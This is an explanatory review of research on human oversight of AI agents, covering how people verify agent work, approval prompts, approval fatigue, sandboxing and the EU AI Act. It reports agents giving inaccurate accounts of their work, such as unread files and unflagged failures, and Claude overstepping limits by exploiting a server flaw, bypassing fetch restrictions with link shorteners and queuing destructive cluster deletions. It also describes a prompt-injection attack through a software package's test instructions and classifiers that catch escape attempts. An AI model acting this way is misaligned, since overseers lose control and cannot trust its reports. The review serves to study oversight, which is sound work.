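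The ticks are a likely reason. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. The checklist looked like an independent check but repeated the claims that people were supposed to be checking.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a display that does offer independent evidence. HANSEL picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them live with the agent's searches and filters applied, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people used it and a standard interface to check eight answers, half of them wrong. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach correct answers with HANSEL and 168 with the standard interface. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement.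 Their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. These averages include both right and wrong judgements, so they don't show how much of the extra confidence was misplaced. But some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run the code an agent gives them, which should make its errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who used an agent to complete six short Python tasks. Each solution had to pass an automatic test before the participant could submit it. Participants were told that the test covered only basic functionality.

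The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the test fail and produced a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the requirements but didn't make the test fail. In a billing task, for example, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the defective version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund is a simple way to expose this, since the balance should be zero.

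Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The other 43 attempts failed at different points:

- In 6, participants relied on the automatic test alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
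- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did more than the minimum. Most failures to catch the error happened because the extra checks could not have revealed it. In the billing task, for instance, entering a cancelled charge would have been a sensible test, but the defective program handled cancellations correctly.

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication that they had failed. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. In the hardest task, the program merged gym classes scheduled back to back. Only one of 12 participants fixed this defect, but their average confidence was 4.1. In the billing task, nine of 12 fixed the defect, and average confidence was 4.5.

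Time on the task differed much more. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have saved the failed attempts. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the one they fixed. This doesn't show that more thorough checking led to the fix either, because finding a bug gives people good reason to feel thorough.

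Knowledge of the subject helped: beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written statements about how a piece of code behaves. They judged 74 percent of the correct statements accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Explanations of the statements gave no overall benefit.

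Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed before they started the last three. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 percent. Participants still made extra checks in roughly 92 percent of attempts, but the checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence did not change. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since no comparison group went without the feedback.

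A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit the idea that a single success restores trust. However, the 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across all silent defects, participants resolved 39 percent before they had seen a visible failure and 40 percent after. The effect would need testing in a larger study before designers could rely on it.

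### What should a review display show?

A checklist of requirements seems better than a flowchart of reasonable-looking steps because it directs attention to the outcome. But each tick needs evidence besides the agent's claim. For the pizza order, the display could show the cart itself next to "three items". When there is too much for a person to compare, software can check the agent's report against the log. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with a language model, guided by the types of false claim they had found. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that covers both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when asked only to look for unfaithful claims. But such a detector would not have helped the teacher at the aquarium, because the agent accurately reported the price on the website.

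To catch problems like the teacher's, people need a list of the agent's assumptions, ideally with their consequences. Showing every step does not provide this. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people liked having an agent's work broken into steps, but they still could not tell why it had chosen one option over another or what calculation had produced a value.

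The experiment in *Agentic Path Maps* went further and showed people what the agent could have done instead. Forty-eight people with some training in statistics looked at AI-generated analyses of two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Different but defensible methods gave answers ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always one with an extreme result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded each person's estimate before and after, and calculated how far it had moved towards the result on display:

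weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the analysis, and 1 means they adopted its result. People gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight when they could see alternatives. They also took over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding. Going from three analyses to nine added less benefit, so a small sample may be enough. People seem to need this help, because when the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative method or variable. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for everyday use, where the agent's single answer would not always be extreme. Because the questions had no agreed answer, the experiment measured how strongly people anchored on a result, not whether they caught mistakes.

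Reviewers also need to know where the agent did not look. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. A review display could easily supply part of this information by listing the files the agent never opened. Smyth and colleagues identified such files from an agent's log, without asking the agent. HANSEL does something similar for web pages. When one agent named the bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia without consulting any website, HANSEL had no evidence page to show, and the empty display would have alerted the user.

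For defects like those in the Python tasks, the display would have to help people choose a test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems explain what a passed test shows, point out untested requirements, and help people interpret the results. In the billing task, the display could include a note that no test so far includes a refund, with a field for entering one. The user would predict the balance before running the program, so that a wrong result would stand out. Nobody has yet shown that such prompts work. If the agent that wrote the code also picks the tests, it may overlook the same requirement in both.

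### Will better agents make this less of a problem?

The exact catch rates from these experiments should not be applied to today's systems, because the experiments were small and newer agents outperform most of those they used. The Magentic-UI studies ran on GPT-4o and later GPT-5, and the agents in the HANSEL tasks were right only about 40 percent of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues planted their defects, so their results don't depend on how good the agent was, but the errors a current agent makes on a large project may be quite different from a bug planted in a single function.

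However, more capable agents do not seem to report more candidly. The agents that left files unread without saying so included ones based on Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all released in 2026. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it left 71 tasks unsolved. Its claims of success were still more reliable, with 81 percent correct compared with 45 percent for the weaker agent.

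Rarer errors may also be harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label images miss a larger share of their targets when the targets are rare. Nobody has established that this holds for people reviewing an agent's work, but the lapse after a single correct task in the Python study would fit this pattern. Suppose an agent makes 30 errors in 100 tasks and its reviewer misses half of them, so 15 get through. A better agent makes five errors, and the reviewer, who now expects none, misses four. Fewer errors get through, but the reviewer has checked 100 results to catch one error instead of 15, and will be tempted to stop checking. Stopping may be reasonable for recipes, but not for medical records or a payment system.

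Reviewers probably catch more errors in the laboratory than they would in everyday use. In the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies, participants knew that their job was to judge the answer, and they had several minutes to do it with a researcher nearby. Several said they would not check so carefully in everyday life. But some of the programmers said they checked less because nothing was at stake.

Better agents will still make errors when users leave out information the agents need. The teacher's agent could read every page of the aquarium's website correctly and still not know where the children lived. It would have to ask before buying the tickets, or the teacher would have to see what it had assumed in time to change it.

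## How can a person direct an AI agent and stop it in time?

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy tickets to a science museum for two adults and two children on Saturday. The agent could misunderstand the request, plan to buy from the wrong website, pick the wrong date or pay for something the person doesn't want. The later the person corrects such a mistake, the more work it takes to fix, and after the payment it may be too late.

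Magentic-UI, the browser agent from some of the error-finding experiments, has a control for most of these moments. Its developers at Microsoft, including Amershi and Kamar from the 2019 proposal, built it to study how people can stay involved in an agent's work. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a lead agent that writes a plan and assigns its steps to specialised agents, such as one that operates the browser. It can also assign steps to the user, whom it treats as another member of the team.

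### Asking, restating and confirming

The lead agent first judges whether a request is clear and asks a question if it is not. For the museum, it might ask how old the children are. Asking prevents errors only when the agent notices that information is missing. The agent that priced a teacher's aquarium tickets never asked where the children lived, because it had already assumed an answer.

A clerk at a ticket desk would ask for the children's ages, restate the order ("two adults and two under-twelves for this Saturday") and wait for the customer to confirm it. This is grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. Restating can catch errors that asking misses, since the customer may correct an assumption the clerk never thought to question.

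Language models have tended to check for shared understanding much less often than people do. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, compared models' replies with what people had said at the same points in real conversations, such as tutoring sessions. The models were on average 77.5 percent less likely to ask a clarifying question, acknowledge what the other person had said or otherwise establish shared understanding. Training on people's preferences between answers made them do this even less, perhaps because a direct answer looks better than a question to someone judging a single reply. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), also led by Shaikh, analyzed logs of conversations with chatbots. The chatbots were three times less likely than people to start a clarification, and early failures to reach shared understanding predicted later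 breakdowns.

Newer agents stop to ask the user questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13 percent were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

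Nobody has a good measure of when an agent should ask the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues told their lead agent to do its best with the other agents before asking. But when 12 people tried the system on the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier, five wanted it to ask more questions about vague requests. One suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about budget and diet. Two preferred getting all the questions at once.

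A restatement is most useful when it describes what the system is about to do. If an agent replies "I will select 12 December, two adult tickets and two child tickets", the user can spot a wrong date, whereas "You'd like tickets for Saturday" only repeats the request. Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool on this principle in *"What It Wants Me To Say"* (2023). A language model turned the user's request into code, and the tool translated the code back into plain-language steps, which the user could edit and resubmit. In a study with 24 people, this helped users understand what the tool could do and how to phrase their requests.

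### A plan that people can edit

Once the request seems clear, Magentic-UI shows a plan as a list of steps. The user can edit a step, send a message asking for changes or accept the plan, and the agent does not start until the user accepts. If the plan is to search a reseller for tickets, a user who knows that the museum sells them only on its own site can correct it.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a plan is needed. In older software, the user chooses each operation, such as deleting a word. With AI, the user describes an outcome and the system chooses the operations. The person and the system therefore have to agree on what to do, how to do it, and whether the result is right. Agreeing on how to do it can be difficult because the system may work in a way that gives a person nothing to steer, a problem the paper calls the *process gulf*.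 An image generator, for example, starts from random noise, whereas a painter starts with a sketch.

Their remedy is a *surrogate process*, a simplified representation of the AI's work that people can understand and control, even though the AI works differently internally. One example is the plan that Magentic-UI shows users. According to Mozannar and colleagues, this plan does not match the agent's internal representation, but the system must be able to translate any edit into the agent's own plan. They considered writing plans as computer programs, which would allow more complex instructions but be harder for users to read.

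A surrogate process gives people control only if the agent responds to their edits and keeps to the plan. Magentic-UI did not always do both. Four of the 12 users said that it followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes. One of them complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

A plan can be wrong even if the agent follows it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. They varied how much people took part in planning and execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. A sensible plan for the museum, such as "open the museum's website,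 choose Saturday, pay", doesn't show which ticket category the agent will pick.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a little help from a user improves an agent's results, using a second language model as the user. On 162 test questions, the agent completed 30.3 percent alone and 51.9 percent with the simulated user, which had notes on how to solve each question. The agent asked for help in only 10 percent of the tasks. However, the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks. It was always available and well informed, unlike most people who use an agent while doing something else.

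### Taking over, approving and undoing

While the agent works, Magentic-UI shows its browser live, and the user can pause the agent at any time. If the agent is looking at Monday's prices instead of Saturday's, the user can click on Saturday in the same browser, tell the agent what has changed and let it continue. One of the 12 users corrected this kind of date mistake. Taking over works well for mistakes the user sees, but someone who has switched to another window will miss mistakes made there. Even after noticing that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, one user decided to trust it anyway.

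A different control, the *action guard*, covers the payment and can stop the agent until the user approves. Developers classify each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file always is, so the agent has to ask. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether the user needs to approve the click. Because people pay on websites by clicking a button, approval of a payment depends on the model recognising that the click commits money.

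Half of the 12 users thought they should not have to approve adding an item to a cart, while several wanted to approve payments. The guard only let users accept or refuse an action, and four asked for a third option. Someone buying the museum tickets, for example, might want to answer "yes, but for the afternoon". An approval prompt also protects buyers only from mistakes they can see in it. A prompt that reads "Pay $70?" prevents an unexpected purchase, but not the purchase of the wrong tickets. It would also need to show the date, the ticket categories, the refund terms and anything the agent had assumed.

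Undoing is the least developed of these controls. Four users wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there. Magentic-UI saves the agents' internal state at intervals so that a user can resume a session later, but restoring an earlier state would not refund a museum ticket, which depends on the museum. An agent could make a purchase easier to undo by choosing refundable tickets, or by reserving tickets and paying later.

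### How developers supervise agents in practice

Software developers have more practice at supervising agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, nearly all of whom used agents at work several times a week. They found four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting rules before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
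- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and dividing the task into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the result, which the developers talked about most.

Developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked closely at an agent's reasoning as it worked. Those who tried to correct an agent partway through found this unreliable. One developer said that the agent "doesn't get back on track", so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Several developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. In Magentic-UI's tests, the median run took 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, which gives some support for using run time as a warning sign. However, run time would not reveal a mistake the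 agent makes quickly, such as buying the wrong ticket.

The developers also used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. The shortcuts are still risky because agents' reports of their work are often inaccurate, defective code can pass its tests, and different models tend to make the same mistakes.

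Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. People who leave an agent to work for hours may need to monitor it more.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene.

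That is plausible, but the data do not show whether the interruptions came in time. A user who approves every step can redirect the agent at the next prompt instead of interrupting it, so interruptions would rise once the prompts stopped, even if nobody was watching more closely. Also, people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

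### How long does it take to step in?

An interruption works only if the person can notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is done. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to first respond to the request. The car in the Culver City crash gave its driver 0.49 seconds. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let drivers in a simulator take over without any urgency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Regaining full control takes longer, and Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

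A person directing an agent often has to read before acting. In Magentic-UI's tests, steps were typically about five seconds apart. Adults read English at roughly 240 words per minute, or about 20 words between steps. Someone who returns to the agent after ten minutes will find about 120 new steps.

Sometimes even a single step does too much damage. In one internal session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed the training work of hundreds of machines. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the screen probably couldn't have stopped them once they started.

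Unlike a car at motorway speed, software can usually wait for a person to decide. An agent can delay a payment until the user has read the order, unless the museum's website stops reserving the tickets first. For actions like this, designers need the agent to stop at the right point and show what the person needs to know, rather than needing the person to react quickly.

### Approving everything, or only what matters

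The simplest way to make an agent wait is to require approval for every action, but people soon stop reading the requests, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented, so they were willing to disagree when the decision seemed worth considering.

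In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

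Anthropic ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it considers risky. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published totals imply the following overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People who saw far fewer requests might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

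The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product, and it did not report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same test. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 11 percent of the harmful actions would still have got through, and asks for more independent confirmation.

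In everyday use, many people turn approvals off, so a system designed to require approval for every action can end up running without any. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled.

An agent that asked for approval only before consequential actions would make far fewer requests. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its developer platform are irreversible. If the same rate held for web tasks of 12 steps each, a person who approved every step of ten tasks would answer 120 requests, and about one of them would involve an action they couldn't undo.

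The system then has to identify that one action, which may look like all the others. A button labelled "Continue" can open the next page or complete a purchase. In programming, the same command can send code to a team's private store or make it public, so Anthropic now has its classifier check the destination first. A reversible action can still do harm before it is undone, as when a private document is public for an hour.

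Auto mode makes most of these decisions without the user. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approvals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This saves people's attention for the remaining requests but gives them fewer natural moments to notice that the work has gone wrong. Auto mode aims to catch destructive or unauthorised actions and is not designed to notice mistakes in permitted ones, such as a purchase for the wrong day.

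### Limiting the agent in advance

The third option is to restrict what the agent can do. Magentic-UI runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, with its own browser that doesn't share the user's passwords or logins. The user can also list the websites it may visit, and it must ask before visiting any others. For the museum tickets, the person could give the agent a prepaid card with $80 on it. The agent might still buy the wrong tickets, but it couldn't spend more than $80, even if it worked quickly and nobody was watching.

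Such limits take effort to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom spent a lot of time configuring their agents while others accepted the default settings. Willison still prefers such limits. In his example, an outside software package has routine-looking instructions for running its tests, but they tell the agent to run a second package that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this, but an agent without access to sensitive data could not leak it.

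The limits set on an agent can also have gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases in which Claude did something it should not have done on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

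Each group calls for a different control. Requiring a person's approval before the agent submits a form could have prevented the second group, provided that the person read the request. The link-shortening cases are harder because Claude found a route that the existing limit didn't cover. A rule about which addresses a tool may open is weaker than a barrier that blocks all outside connections. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the stronger barrier after the investigation, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

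Few users could do the same, because an agent needs web access to buy museum tickets. They need several controls that fail in different ways. A spending limit caps the loss and an automatic check can block obviously dangerous actions, so a person can review the plan and the payment carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar combination for its test environments. When a classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who investigates but doesn't have to react in time to stop it.

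### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these controls a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

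These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to postpone them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allows the European Commission to limit how far the article applies to some regulated products where other EU product laws already provide equal or better protection.

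An agent that buys museum tickets would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not normally apply to it. Article 14 also does not apply directly to driver assistance in cars, which come under separate vehicle laws. Where it does apply, the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that frequent approval requests would be a poor way to make oversight effective.

A stop button also needs more thought for an agent than for a factory machine, because stopping immediately may leave things in an unsafe state. If the user stops the ticket agent just after it clicks "Pay", the museum may take the money, but the user gets no confirmation and tries again. It would be safer for the agent to check whether the payment went through, report the result and then stop.

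## Do AI systems fail where people expect them to?

Checking an agent's work, approving its payments and taking over from it all require time, so people can't do them for every output. They have to decide where a system needs watching, mostly based on what they have already seen it do. This can lead to misplaced trust, which Amershi and colleagues listed among the challenges to verification. High average accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because nobody uses a system on an average sample of cases.

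*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two models that answer maths questions. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, which builds on the single-variable kind. Model A gets only the arithmetic right, so it is 33 percent accurate. Model B gets the arithmetic and multivariable questions right but fails the single-variable ones, so it is 67 percent accurate. Someone who tries model A soon sees it fail at calculus and gives it only arithmetic, where it makes no mistakes. Someone who sees model B solve a multivariable problem will reasonably assume that it can do the easier kind too, and give it all 300 questions, of which it gets 100 wrong.

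Model B's user also gets 100 more right answers, but the less accurate model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

### How people generalise from one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalization function* for how people predict whether a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them whether it had answered a different question correctly, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

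Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom didn't affect what people expected in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples. Given one new pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT distinguished them correctly 81 percent of the time, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. Wrong answers seem to affect people's beliefs more than right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a change in belief averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

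The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. The score for each question is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight given to mistakes. They rescaled the average so that 1 is the best possible score. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence that it is right is above α/(1 + α).

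| Confidence the user needs | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50 percent and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

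The reversal is modest. At 99 percent, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, which was about 38 percent for GPT-4 and 39 percent for Alpaca. The rescaling also removes nearly all the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. In addition, the beliefs in this part of the study were BERT's predictions, not people's own answers. A safer reading is that people would have been no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of a much weaker model.

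One explanation for unexpected AI failures is that people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT got 82 percent of them right and people got 67 percent, but how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems, and they lowered their expectations most after it failed an easy one.

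In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems. People were right 78 percent of the time on the easy ones and 23 percent on the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard ones. But 34 percent of participants ended up giving the AI both kinds when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

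In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. They used it less when they saw more errors, but unlike in earlier work, errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. The stronger reaction found earlier may depend on the task, or people may have got used to AI making unexpected errors.

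### Are easy questions safe?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of 32 language models, up to GPT-4, with how hard people expected the questions to be. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a list.

Overall, the models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard. (Dreyfuss and Raux found no such link, but all their problems were school maths, whereas Zhou and colleagues' additions had up to 100 digits.) But the models also made errors on easy questions, where people are least likely to check. Apart from GPT-4 on the easier science questions, they had almost no range of difficulty in which they could be relied on not to err. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A model that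 can add 50-digit numbers may still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", yet succeed when the same sum is written as "3913 + 92 =".

Older models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle, so the user could at least see that something was wrong. Models trained to follow instructions more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. In a separate study, people who judged whether the models' answers were correct accepted wrong ones at nearly every level of difficulty, except for easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. They could tell that a question was hard, but this didn't make them reject more answers.

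All of these models are now old, and later tests suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from a set of simple tests. Those questions had caused most of the models' apparent errors on most of the tests, but almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every test. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured whether models could still follow an instruction when its wording or details changed slightly. On instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96 percent on the standard test to 88 percent on this stricter one, while the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83 to 40 percent. GPT-5 was much more predictable, but it still failed three times as often as on the standard test. Models newer than GPT-5 may well do better.

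### The model's confidence and the user's

The probabilities a language model assigns to different answers often give some indication that an answer is doubtful, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

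The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The gap was larger because the researchers had chosen many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. The same level of trust would be less misplaced on everyday questions.

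Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am sure". So Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to agree. In this simulation, people were better at judging which answers were right, but they did not answer more questions correctly themselves, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one without checking a source.

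### How misplaced trust can cancel out a better AI

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when AI improves but people overestimate it. They collected no data to test the model. In the model, a worker has a fixed number of hours for a series of projects. The worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends time t checking and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs − t), where s is the AI's scale and α is how much scale helps with this kind of work. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses the checking time they expect to maximize the number of successful projects.

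The table applies these equations to a worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. In the second and third rows, the worker's guess for α is about three and a half times too high.

| | AI's success rate alone | Worker's estimate of it | Checking time per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 69 min | 47 | 32 |
| Smaller AI | 10% | 29% | 37 min | 62 | 32 |
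| Larger AI | 18% | 50% | None | 100 | 18 |
| Larger AI, correct estimate | 18% | 18% | 51 min | 54 | 35 |

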